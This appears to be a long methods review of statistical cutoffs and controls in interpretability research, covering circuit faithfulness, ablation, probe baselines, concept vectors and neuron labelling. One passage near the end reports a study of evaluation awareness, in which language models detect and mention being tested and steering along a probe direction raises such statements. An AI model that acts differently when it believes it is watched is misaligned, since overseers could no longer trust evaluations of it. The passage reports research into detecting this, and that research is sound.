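| Acronym | 7.8 | 20.2 | 33.8 |

On Greater-Than, faithfulness under zero replacement ranked pairs of circuits slightly less accurately than chance. In the misranked pairs, the circuit that looked better scored an average of 25.5 percentage points lower on the reference measure.

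The second experiment used circuits from automated methods, with 30 runs of each method on each task. Under resampling, faithfulness misranked 13.2% of the pairs from Edge-SP (which learns by gradient descent which edges to keep), 15.9% from EAP, 20.6% from ACDC and 24.4% from EAP-IG. These percentages are higher than in the first experiment, but the average gap in the misranked pairs was only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points, depending on the method. Each circuit had 100 test prompts with three sets of replacement activations per prompt, so one point is about three answers in 300. Geng and colleagues set no minimum gap, and many of these pairs are probably near-ties whose order could change with another 100 prompts.

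Logit difference and probability difference, used as faithfulness measures, misranked about as many discovered pairs as KL divergence did. Across all three kinds of ablation, all three measures ranked the wrong circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons. The gap was at least five points in only 144 of these, or 0.9% of all comparisons.

The yardstick is measured under resampling, so the high figures for zero replacement show that the two methods rank circuits differently. The study counts every such difference as an error by zero replacement. There are good reasons to prefer resampling, which at least uses activations the network actually produces, but if the yardstick had used zero replacement, resampling might have looked unreliable instead. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit that matches the model on every answer may still not be the mechanism the model uses.

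They attribute the misrankings to context distortion, their term for the altered inputs that a circuit's components receive from outside it, which some circuits tolerate better than others. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs with a gap of at least half a point, restored the full model's activations on random subsets of the connections outside the circuits, and recomputed the faithfulness scores. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one subset reversed the ranking on both the original and the held-out prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough.

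This shows that the ranking can depend on a few signals from outside the circuit. It is weaker evidence that distorted signals caused the misranking, because the search tried up to 50 subsets for each pair, so a close ranking had many chances to flip. Measuring how often the same search overturns a correct ranking would provide a useful comparison. The restored activations may also supply information that the circuit could not compute alone.

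A researcher choosing between two circuits can at least check whether the one with the higher faithfulness score still scores higher under a different ablation method. If it doesn't, there is little reason to prefer it.

### Why a small effect does not show irrelevance

Necessity tests have a different weakness. When a researcher ablates the components that normally perform a task, others may take over, as the Backup Name Mover Heads do. Researchers call this self-repair, or the hydra effect. A cutoff on the ablation effect can therefore exclude components that perform most of the task in the intact network.

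Ablating neurons one at a time, or even three at a time, can miss a large effect that appears only when more are ablated together. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) report an extreme example in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*. They looked for the smallest set of neurons whose removal ruins a language model, and they measured the damage by perplexity. A perplexity of 18 means that the model is about as uncertain of the next word as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely ones. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, they found a set of four neurons. Zeroing any one of them raised perplexity from 17.9 to at most 18.5, and zeroing any three raised it to at most 24.9, but zeroing all four raised it to about 1.6 million.

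One remedy is to ablate components in groups, but the number of possible groups grows quickly with group size. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Researchers therefore need a reason to test a particular group, such as similar attention patterns among its heads. They can also hold the rest of the network fixed, as Wang and colleagues did, but that measures a component's direct contribution, not whether the network depends on it.

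### Removing a direction without removing the information

An ablation can also have a small effect because the information is still there. Researchers who have trained a probe often test whether the network uses what the probe reads by deleting the probe's direction from the activations. If *h* is the list of activations and *w* is the direction, scaled to length one, the new activations are

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *w*)*w*

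Some researchers read a large drop in accuracy after an ablation as evidence that the network needs the removed information, and a drop near zero as evidence that it doesn't.

To check whether the deletion worked, Jiang trained a new probe on the altered activations. The networks were small models of several designs, trained on tasks such as Parity (whether a string has had an odd or even number of 1s so far) and Dyck (how deeply nested the current bracket is). In 58 of 60 cases, the new probe's accuracy was within two percentage points of the original's, so the information was still readable from other directions.

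The usual readings of an ablation effect can fail when a network stores a value more than once. Suppose a network stores a yes-or-no value *y* twice, as (*y*, *y*), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, *y*). If the later layers also read the first copy, the network's accuracy collapses. If they read the second copy, accuracy doesn't change. The value is still present in both cases, so neither result shows whether the network needs it, though a large drop does show that the network relied on the first copy.

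A more thorough method, iterative nullspace projection, deletes the probe's direction, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats this until no linear probe beats guessing. On Parity and a task about reordering three items, deleting one direction had removed at most 4.9% of the networks' accuracy above chance. Deleting all the directions the iterative method found, up to a limit of 100 out of 128, removed between 78% and 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and network. Deleting the same number of random directions removed at most 3.9%.

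This is strong evidence against the single-direction test but weaker evidence about how the networks work. In these tasks the value the probe reads is also the correct output, and in most of the ten combinations Jiang deleted it from the last of the network's four layers. Removing nearly every readable trace of the answer just before the output should ruin the answer.

In one exception, a Mamba network trained on Parity still solved the task after 23 deletions had removed all linearly readable information about the answer, with a fresh probe scoring 51.4%. The network may have stored the answer in a form that a linear probe cannot read, and Jiang notes that the method does not cover such forms. A near-zero effect is therefore hard to interpret even after a successful erasure. But retraining the probe at least reveals when the erasure has failed, and it takes far less work than the rest of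 the experiment.

### Cutoffs in use

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanism of Task-Oriented Information Removal in In-Context Learning*, use a fixed cutoff to decide whether ablating an attention head has a large enough effect. They study how a language model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt, such as film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", and propose that the examples make the model discard information irrelevant to the task. To find the heads responsible, they trained a filter that passes only a few task-relevant dimensions of the activations, and measured the share of the activations' total variance that gets through, which they call the covariance flux. They count a head as a "denoising head" if ablating it lowers the covariance flux by more than 5% in relative terms, say from 0.40 to below 0.38.

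The cutoff applies to this internal measure, not to accuracy. Cho and colleagues then ablated all the selected heads together and measured accuracy. This is a sensible design because they tested the heads on a different score from the one they used to select them. On Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy with eight examples fell from 71.0% to 55.0%.

They defend the 5% cutoff by varying it. On one model and dataset, almost any cutoff between 0 and −20% picked out heads that did more damage when ablated than random heads did. They chose 5% from that range, and used 3.5% for another analysis. So their conclusion that such heads exist does not depend on the exact cutoff, but the list of heads does. They say they wanted a set of prominent heads, not a complete list, and an arbitrary cutoff is acceptable for that purpose.

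The same experiment shows how backup behaviour affects the size of a drop. Other heads, called induction heads, can copy a label from the examples to the answer. When the correct label appeared among the examples, ablating the denoising heads of Llama-3.2-1B lowered accuracy from 73.4% to 56.5%. When it did not appear, the induction heads had nothing correct to copy, and accuracy fell from 14.5% to 1.1%. The second drop is smaller in percentage points (13 against 17), but it removes 93% of the model's accuracy instead of 23%. Which effect counts as larger therefore depends on whether the cutoff is set in percentage points or relative to the original accuracy.

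Qin and colleagues set their criticality threshold at 1 on a logarithmic scale, which means a tenfold rise in perplexity. They rank neurons by how much the activations change when they add noise to the input, then zero them from the top of the list until perplexity has risen tenfold. The threshold came from a trial on three models:

| Model | Threshold 0.8 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
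| Gemma-7B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 215 | over 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 45 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |

The entries are the number of neurons the search had to zero. Qin and colleagues chose a threshold of 1 because the search finished on all three models at that value but failed on Qwen2.5-32B at 2. The finding that every model has a small critical set is therefore partly a product of this practical choice. The choice hardly matters for the first two models, because their perplexity rises far past any reasonable cutoff. Qwen2.5-32B only just qualifies, since zeroing 45 neurons raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 7.4 to 101, less than fourteenfold.

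A huge ablation effect is not evidence that a set of neurons represents a concept. When Qin and colleagues zeroed the critical neurons in the three largest models they tested on other tasks, scores on all seven benchmarks, from mathematics to instruction following, fell to zero. One model answered every question with a string of backslashes. This damage was too general to meet the specificity requirement.

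In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (August 2026), Han, Andreas and colleagues compare effects across tasks instead of setting a minimum size. They gave six language models 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they used attribution patching to select the top 0.1% of neurons. They then replaced those neurons' activations with values from altered prompts and measured accuracy on every other task. On average, accuracy fell by 25.9% on tasks from the same domain as the one used to select the neurons, and by 2.5% on tasks from other domains.

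| Neurons selected for | Drop within the domain | Drop in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

A fixed cutoff of 10% would have excluded the social reasoning neurons, although ablating them does four times as much damage in their own domain as elsewhere. Comparing domains also controls for general damage, because ablating neurons like those of Qin and colleagues would lower accuracy similarly in every domain. Han and colleagues report the same pattern with other selection thresholds and with mean and zero ablation.

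Near-identical tasks may account for part of the within-domain average, since the battery includes arithmetic problems in several formats. The top 0.1% rule always selects a set of neurons, even if none are specialised, so the evidence for specialised neurons comes entirely from the contrast between domains. That contrast supports a claim about groups of tasks but does not show what any single neuron in the set represents.

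### What a random set must match

A necessity test of a single set, with no other tasks to compare, needs some other estimate of how much damage to expect. A size-matched random set provides one. The researcher draws many random sets of as many units as the candidate, ablates each in the same way on the same prompts, and counts how many do at least as much damage. With *n* random sets, of which *b* match or exceed the candidate's effect, the p-value is

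p = (1 + *b*) / (1 + *n*)

Adding one to both the numerator and denominator of the p-value counts the candidate as one of the draws, so p can never be zero. With ten random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09. Reaching 0.01 requires at least 99 random sets.

The number of ablated units matters because ablating many units is harmful whichever ones they are. On the Dyck task, Jiang's iterative method removed 100 of the 128 directions in a transformer's first layer, which reduced its accuracy above chance by 93%. Removing 100 random directions reduced it by 59%. With 32 directions, the reductions were 83% and 4%, a much clearer difference.

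Random sets should also come from the same layers as the candidate. Cho and colleagues drew as many random heads from each layer as it had denoising heads. On Llama-3.2-1B, ablating the random sets left accuracy at 67.3% on average, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points, compared with 55.0% for the denoising heads. On an instruction-tuned Qwen model, the corresponding figures were 77.3% and 75.6% (p = 0.18), so the selected heads did no more damage than chance could explain. When the correct label was missing from the examples, the difference on the same model was larger (p = 0.02). The study's p-values match those of a normal curve fitted to the random results, so the smallest ones, around one in a million, depend on the assumed shape of the curve's tail.

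The type of component can matter even more. Most of the neurons that Qin and colleagues found are in the step of each layer where the network compresses its intermediate results before passing them on. Their controls include random sets from an earlier step. Zeroing 10 random neurons there left the perplexity of Llama-3.2-1B at 17.9, but this is weak evidence about whether the four critical neurons are unusual among neurons of their own kind. When these controls used 1,000 random neurons, perplexity averaged 113 with a standard deviation of 191, which is possible only if some of the sets raised it more than tenfold, enough to pass the threshold for being critical.

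If the candidate's units are much more active than most, the control needs to match their activity as well as their number and type. Removing a direction along which the activations vary widely changes the network more than removing one along which they barely vary. Jiang therefore also used random directions whose variance was within 20% of the probe direction's. Deleting these never removed more than 0.4% of the accuracy above chance, so the damage from deleting the probe's direction was not simply due to its variance. In one pretrained model, the probe's direction had no more variance than a random one, and deleting it removed 0.02%. Jiang treats that result as uninformative and excludes any direction with less than three times the variance of a random one.

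The candidate also has an advantage over random sets because researchers chose it for its large effect. Part of the effect measured on the prompts used to choose it may be luck, so a fair comparison tests both the candidate and the random sets on new prompts.

Even a well-matched random set is a fairly weak baseline. Most units in a large network contribute almost nothing to any one task, and in most of Jiang's Parity experiments, ablating random directions caused no measurable drop in performance. Any set with a real role in the task will beat such a baseline, even if it only helps the network process text. Neurons that matter just as much for a different task, as in the comparison by Han and colleagues, are a stricter baseline.

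## How accurate a probe must be

A probe that guesses between two equally common labels will be right about half the time, and beating that rate is a weak standard. If a probe labels 58 of 100 test sentences correctly, the result misses the usual cutoff of 0.05, because guessing would do at least as well about 6.7% of the time. If it labels 580 of 1,000 correctly, the one-sided p-value falls below one in a million, but the probe still mislabels 42% of the sentences.

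Chance accuracy also depends on how common each label is. If 90% of the sentences are in the past tense, a probe that always predicts "past" will be 90% accurate. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on each class, is 50%. Another common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score from the probe than a randomly chosen negative one. A probe that assigns scores at random has an AUROC of about 0.5.

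### Control tasks

Even high accuracy on new sentences may come from memorisation, because the same words keep recurring. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this with part-of-speech tagging, which gives each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as "singular noun". Their control task gives every distinct word a random tag, which it keeps wherever it appears, so "dog" might always be an adverb. No grammatical rule produces these tags, so a probe can only get them right by memorising them word by word. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

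selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

Suppose two probes are both 75% accurate on a yes-or-no property. The first scores 70% on its control task, so its selectivity is 5 points and memorisation could explain most of its accuracy above chance. The second scores 52%, so its selectivity is 23 points and memorisation is a poor explanation. Low selectivity does not show that the property is missing from the activations, because the first probe may not have memorised its answers even though it could have. Barez and colleagues therefore treat low selectivity as inconclusive.

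Hewitt and Liang compared several probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Accuracy on the real tags hardly distinguishes these probes. Shrinking the hidden layer lowered accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 12 points on the control task. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the most popular way to constrain a probe, didn't help, and the larger probe's selectivity with it was 4.1.

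A universal minimum for selectivity would not work, because control tasks differ in difficulty. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find the word that each word grammatically depends on. The control task randomly assigned each distinct word one of three simple rules, such as "always pick the first word in the sentence". The probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. The negative score probably reflects how easy the control was more than whether ELMo's activations contain grammatical structure.

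*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but it has only one tag in the control task, so the best possible solver just memorises each word's tag. High selectivity is therefore evidence against only one alternative explanation for a probe's accuracy, that the probe memorised words.

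*Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that accuracy on the control task comes from the probe alone. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. This would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested otherwise. Hewitt and Liang's own results support the objection. The same kind of linear probe had a selectivity of 26.0 on ELMo's first layer and 31.4 on its second. The probe's capacity was the same for both layers, so the difference must have come from the activations. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer.

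### Counting bits

A probe can also reach high accuracy because it is very large or has a lot of training data. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure both a probe's accuracy and the effort needed to reach it. They imagine a sender who has the activations and the labels, and who transmits the labels in as few bits as possible to a receiver who has only the activations. If the probe gives a label probability *p*, sending that label takes −log₂ *p* bits, which is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5 and 0.15 bits at 0.9.

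In the simpler of their two versions, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block contains *t* labels with *K* possible values each, and costs *t* log₂ *K* bits because there is no probe yet. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, use it to encode the next block, and repeat:

description length = *t* log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p*(next block, given a probe trained on all earlier blocks)

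Suppose a dataset has 1,000 yes-or-no labels. If 100 labels are enough to train a probe that gives every later label a probability of 0.9, encoding all the labels takes 100 + 900 × 0.152, or about 237 bits. If the probe learns nothing until it has seen 800 labels, the total is about 830 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the second needed eight times as much data to learn the pattern.

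On ELMo's first layer, Voita and Titov's probe scored 97.5% on real part-of-speech tags and 91.9% on control tags. The description lengths were much further apart, at 96 and 515 kilobits. On the input layer, which processes each word separately, accuracy was higher on the control tags (96.3% against 93.7%), so selectivity was negative. The real tags still had the shorter description, at 173 kilobits against 302. Voita and Titov also found description length more stable than accuracy across ten probe designs. But a description length such as 96 kilobits can only be interpreted by comparing it with a control task or some other baseline.

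### What each control can rule out

Other controls address the data instead of the probe's capacity. Each of them can rule out a different explanation for a high score:

| Control | What the researcher does | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Reassigns the labels at random among the examples and retrains the probe | Luck, overfitting, or a leak between training and test data |
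| Control task | Gives each word a fixed random label | Memorising words |
| Random directions | Replaces the probe's direction with an arbitrary one | Almost any direction would do as well |
| Surface-feature baseline | Trains a classifier on length, vocabulary and similar features instead of activations | The texts differ in ways that are obvious without the network |
| Description length | Counts the bits needed to transmit the labels | The probe needed great size or a lot of data |

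A further baseline, a probe on a network with random weights, tests whether training put the information there.

A probe can outperform one trained on shuffled labels by using only a surface difference. If the grammatical sentences in a dataset are all shorter than the ungrammatical ones, a probe that uses only length will easily beat the shuffled baseline, because shuffling also breaks the link between label and length.

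Researchers can make a shuffled-label control fairer by shuffling only within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The study therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position, so the control probe can use position too. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

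### Where recent studies set the bar

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, require both statistical significance and a minimum effect. Their probe's direction is the difference between the average activations for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They fit the probe 100 times on different samples of sentences and compare the accuracies with those of probes fitted to shuffled labels. A probe succeeds if its average accuracy is at least 5 percentage points higher than that of the shuffled-label probes, and the difference is significant after correction for multiple tests.

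Li and Kim based the 5-point margin on probes tested where the two versions of a sentence are still identical. In "These dogs like/likes to jump", the versions first differ at the verb, so a probe on "dogs" should do no better than chance. Such probes scored between 2.62 points below and 1.65 points above chance, and Li and Kim set the margin well outside that range. The margin probably matters more than the significance test, because the 100 runs reuse the same pool of sentences, so adding runs would shrink the p-value without adding evidence.

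The margin still allows weak probes, since one with 56% accuracy can count as a success. In the first experiment, Li and Kim fitted probes to examples from linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested them on 67 datasets of other grammatical contrasts. The share of successes ranged from 13.4% for the smallest model to 94.0% for Qwen3-14B. To check whether the probes were detecting improbable sentences rather than ungrammatical ones, they also fitted probes to improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.19 points in any model.

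Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, had much less data. On 100 prompts that mildly conflicted with commonly trained values, Llama-3.3-70B asked a clarifying question 42 times. Jalal-Kamali trained a probe to predict these cases from the activations just before the model began its answer. With 8,192 activations per example and only 100 examples, a probe can fit any training labels perfectly. Jalal-Kamali therefore measured balanced accuracy on held-out prompts, then reran the whole procedure 200 times per layer with shuffled labels, including the choice of how strongly to penalise large weights. From layer 16 onward, the probe trained on the real labels beat all 200 shuffled runs, which gives a p-value of 1/201, or about 0.005.

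Rerunning the whole procedure, including fitting the probe, matters because each refit varies. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, simulated data with no real effect and compared two tests at a nominal false positive rate of 5%. Resampling the test items while keeping the fitted probe fixed gave false positives in up to 8.7% of cases, compared with 2.0–2.5% when the probe was refitted to shuffled labels.

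Jalal-Kamali's probe peaked at a balanced accuracy of 0.87, but a control probe on a much smaller Llama model, which had not written any of the answers, reached 0.72 on the same prompts. Some prompts are more ambiguous than others, and any competent model can detect that. A reader who looked only at the shuffled-label test would credit the large model's state with all 37 points above chance, even though 22 of them could be obtained from a model that played no part in the behaviour. Jalal-Kamali acknowledges that some of the remaining 15-point gap may come from the larger model reading the prompt in more detail.

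Braun studies contamination, where a model has seen a benchmark's questions during training. A probe might detect this by separating suspect questions from similar ones the model has not seen. But researchers often build the two groups from texts published at different dates, so a classifier with no access to the model can tell them apart by topic and style. Braun therefore requires a baseline classifier that uses features such as word embeddings, character sequences, length and punctuation, along with probabilities from an independent model.

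Braun found that subtracting the baseline's accuracy from the probe's does not work. In simulations without contamination, a test using the largest such difference across layers gave false positives 3% of the time when the baseline had 96 features and 99% of the time when it had 1,200. The extra features made the surface difference harder to learn from a few hundred items, so the baseline's accuracy fell from 65% to 57% and the probe's easily exceeded it. Selectivity has a similar weakness, since a control that is hard to learn makes any probe look good.

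Braun's alternative compares accuracy across layers, using weights *w* that add up to zero. If *A* is the probe's accuracy at a layer and *B* is the baseline's, then

Σ *w*(*A* − *B*) = Σ *w A*

and the baseline drops out. A further correction subtracts the pattern across layers that surface differences alone would produce, which Braun estimates by splitting the uncontaminated questions into two unlike groups. On real models, one result had a p-value of 0.0075. The correction was itself an uncertain estimate, however, and including that uncertainty raised the p-value to 0.0745. Braun reports no contamination verdict. A control is also a measurement, so its error belongs in the comparison.

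### Concept vectors

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) combines a probe with a measure of the network's sensitivity. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced it for image classifiers. To test whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", they collect striped images and random images, and train a linear classifier to separate their activations in one layer. The concept vector **v** points at right angles to the boundary, towards the striped side. For each zebra image, they then calculate whether a small step along **v** would raise the network's logit *h* for "zebra":

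TCAV score = (number of zebra images with ∇*h* · **v** > 0) / (number of zebra images)

Even a meaningless set of images produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new set of random images each time. They accept the concept if a t-test, corrected for two tests, shows that the average score differs from 0.5. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) instead compare the concept's scores with those of vectors trained only on random images. This baseline is better because the scores of meaningless vectors may not average 0.5.

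With 500 runs, even an average score of 0.52 can pass TCAV's t-test. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) reports that this t-test had a false positive rate of 100% on the concepts the paper considered, compared with 0% for a test that retrained the concept vector on shuffled labels. According to the paper, the t-test failed because it assumes a normal distribution and underestimates how much the scores of meaningless vectors vary.

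*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) found that adding random images reduces the score's variance at first, but that the variance then often levels off. This is probably because ∇*h* · **v** is so close to zero for some images that a tiny change in **v** flips its sign.

Choosing another layer can even reverse the conclusion. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on synthetic images of coloured shapes, where linear classifiers could identify the shapes with over 93% accuracy in every layer. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next. To measure how common this is, they take the share of layers whose score is above the random baseline and calculate

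consistency = |2 × (share − 0.5)|

which is 1 if all layers agree and 0 if they split evenly. The average was 0.841 on the synthetic images and 0.868 on a network trained on photographs. Most concepts were fairly consistent, but 23% and 14% of the scores respectively were 0.5 or lower. With four layers, a score of 0.5 means that one of them disagrees with the other three.

A concept vector can also pick up a second concept. When Nicolson and colleagues made triangles the only red shapes in the training images, "red" got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", though colour was irrelevant to the label. The network recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, so the researchers think it is unlikely to have relied on red. A higher probe accuracy or a smaller p-value would not have revealed the mistake.

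### Readable but unused

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a probe can find a property that a network does not need for its task. Their networks judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained one version only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on an equally large sample of the ordinary data.

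They then probed both networks for tense, using different verbs in the probe's training and test sentences so that memorising verbs would not help. For one type of network, the probe's accuracy was 82.8% after past-tense training and 82.9% after ordinary training. Results were similar when probing whether subjects and objects were singular or plural. High probe accuracy was therefore not evidence that the network's task had required the property.

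Much of the information came from the word embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a network first represents each word. Ravichander and colleagues had started with embeddings trained earlier on other text. When they started with random embeddings instead, accuracy on tense fell to about 63%, again with almost no difference between the two versions. The most striking scores therefore mainly reflect information from the earlier training, though the network still encoded a smaller amount that its task didn't require. In an artificial task about the first letters of strings, a probe could also detect an irrelevant letter that the researchers had inserted at random.

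The experiment shows that the training task did not require tense, which is weaker than showing that the trained network ignores it. Ravichander and colleagues did not change the tense information in the activations to see whether the answers changed. Their networks were also small and predate most current language models. But one counterexample, even in a small network, is enough to refute the inference that information a probe can read must be needed for the task.

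Ravichander and colleagues agree that probes are still useful for the narrower claim that information is available to a later system that reuses the activations. They add that a failed probe may be more informative than a successful one, but this depends on the probe, since a linear probe can miss information that isn't encoded linearly.

Probes may also be able to read information before the network can express it. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave an early version of the language model Pythia-1B the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", and the model preferred "is". When they applied the output weights from the end of training to the same final hidden state, the result was "are". Probes could already read whether the subject was singular or plural, and probes fitted to shuffled labels stayed below 56% accuracy on the main test sets. A test based on the model's output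 would have dated its knowledge of the subject's number too late.

After training a probe, researchers can intervene on the network to test whether it uses the property. Jalal-Kamali subtracted the average activation before other answers from the average before clarifying questions, then added or subtracted the resulting direction while the model wrote. This changed the rate of clarifying questions from 40% to as low as 0% and as high as 86%. Deleting the direction in every layer reduced the number of clarifying questions from 21 to 9 in one set of 50 prompts and from 23 to 5 in another, while deleting a random direction left 19 and 23. These results are much stronger evidence that the model uses the property than the probe's accuracy is.

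Steering along a probe's direction can change a model's output even when the probe's scores barely predict its normal behaviour. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that told a model it was talking to either a real user or an evaluator. In all six models, the direction separated ordinary chats from benchmark questions with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. They then compared each prompt's probe score with how openly the model mentioned being tested. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction did better. In the models they steered, however, pushing activations along the probe's direction increased such statements by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The low correlations are hard to interpret because at least 93.9% of each model's answers scored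 zero, which left almost no variation to predict. The steering result shows only that a large artificial change to the activations can affect the output, and the model may rarely use the direction that way on its own.

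## Cutoffs for assigning a concept to neurons

A probe uses thousands of activations at once, so its accuracy does not show which neurons encode a property. To find those neurons, researchers score how closely each neuron matches a named concept and keep the ones that pass a cutoff. They have usually set the cutoff by convention or at a percentile, not from a null baseline.

### Overlap with labelled pixels

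In an image classifier, a neuron produces a map of activations, one for each location in the image. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compare these maps with the labels in a large image collection, which cover 1,197 concepts such as objects, textures and colours. For each neuron, they mark the 0.5% of locations, across all the images, where its activation is highest. The neuron's score for a concept is the intersection over union (IoU):

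IoU = (pixels that are marked and show the concept) / (pixels that are marked, show the concept, or both)

"Network Dissection" calls a neuron a detector of a concept if the intersection over union (IoU) of the neuron's thresholded activation map and the concept's segmentation mask is above 0.04. If several concepts pass, it labels the neuron with the one that has the highest IoU.

How strict this cutoff is depends on the concept's size. If a concept covers 0.5% of the pixels, a neuron passes when about 8% of the pixels it marks show the concept. That is lenient but still far above chance, since random marks would have an IoU of about 0.0025. If a colour covers 20% of the pixels, the highest possible IoU is about 0.5/20, or 0.025, because the neuron marks only 0.5% of pixels. A neuron that responded only to that colour would therefore fail.

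The cutoff of 0.04 is a convention. Bau and colleagues report that changing it affects the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compare. This supports using 0.04 to compare networks, but not to label individual neurons. When they showed people the most active image patches for neurons in one network's last convolutional layer, the raters accepted 71% of the method's labels, compared with 91% of labels written by humans. For the first layer, the raters accepted 37% and 82%, respectively.

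They also ran something close to a null baseline by replacing the 256 neurons of one layer with 256 random mixtures of them, which together hold exactly the same information. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, which is good evidence that single neurons in this network are more than arbitrary directions. The remaining 20% shows how many concepts can pass the cutoff without single neurons having any special role. They used the experiment only to test whether neurons are special, though they could also have used it to choose a stricter cutoff.

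### A share of the highest score

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for neurons that store facts in BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", they raise one neuron's activation from zero to its actual value *w* in 20 steps and, as in EAP-IG, average the slope, here of *P*, the probability of "Dublin":

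score = *w* · (1/20) Σ ∂*P*/∂*w*

Each neuron's score is computed by changing only that neuron, so it approximates how much the right answer's probability would fall if that neuron alone were set to zero. The method keeps every neuron that scores more than 0.2 times the highest score on the prompt. Another neuron therefore needs more than 2 percentage points to pass when the top neuron contributes 10, but just over 0.002 when the top neuron contributes 0.01. As a result, at least one neuron passes on any prompt with a positive score, even if no neuron matters much.

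A second cutoff removes neurons that respond to a prompt's wording rather than to the fact it expresses. Dai and colleagues start by keeping only neurons that pass the first cutoff on more than 70% of the prompts for the same fact. They then raise or lower that percentage in steps of 5 points until the average fact has between two and five neurons, out of 36,864. Because they chose the cutoff to produce an average in this range, their result of 4.13 neurons per fact is not evidence that BERT stores each fact in a handful of neurons.

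The better evidence comes from tests that were not used to set the cutoffs. Zeroing a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. When Dai and colleagues used the same two-step procedure to select neurons by raw activation instead, zeroing those neurons lowered the probability by only 1.5%. On new text from the web, the knowledge neurons had an average activation of 0.485 when a sentence mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, and 0.019 when it mentioned only the first. These neurons are clearly related to their facts, but the model kept about 71% of the original probability without them, so they are probably not the only place where it stores the facts.

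### Low entropy across languages

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, ask which neurons a multilingual model needs for a particular language. They run Wikipedia text in each language through the model and record how often each neuron's activation is positive. They divide a neuron's rates by their sum to get shares *q*, and calculate

entropy = −Σ *q* ln *q*

The entropy is low if one or two languages account for most of the neuron's activity. A neuron that is active on 60% of French words and 2% of words in each of six other languages has an entropy of 0.75. If it were equally active in all seven, the entropy would be 1.95. But rates of 0.6% and 0.02% also give 0.75, so a second cutoff has to exclude neurons that are rarely active in any language.

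Tang and colleagues use two percentile cutoffs. They select the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, and require each neuron's activation rate in at least one language to be above the 95th percentile of all rates, which is 0.515 in LLaMA-2 70B. Because the 1% cutoff is a percentage, it would select about 23,000 of this model's 2.29 million neurons even if none were specific to a language.

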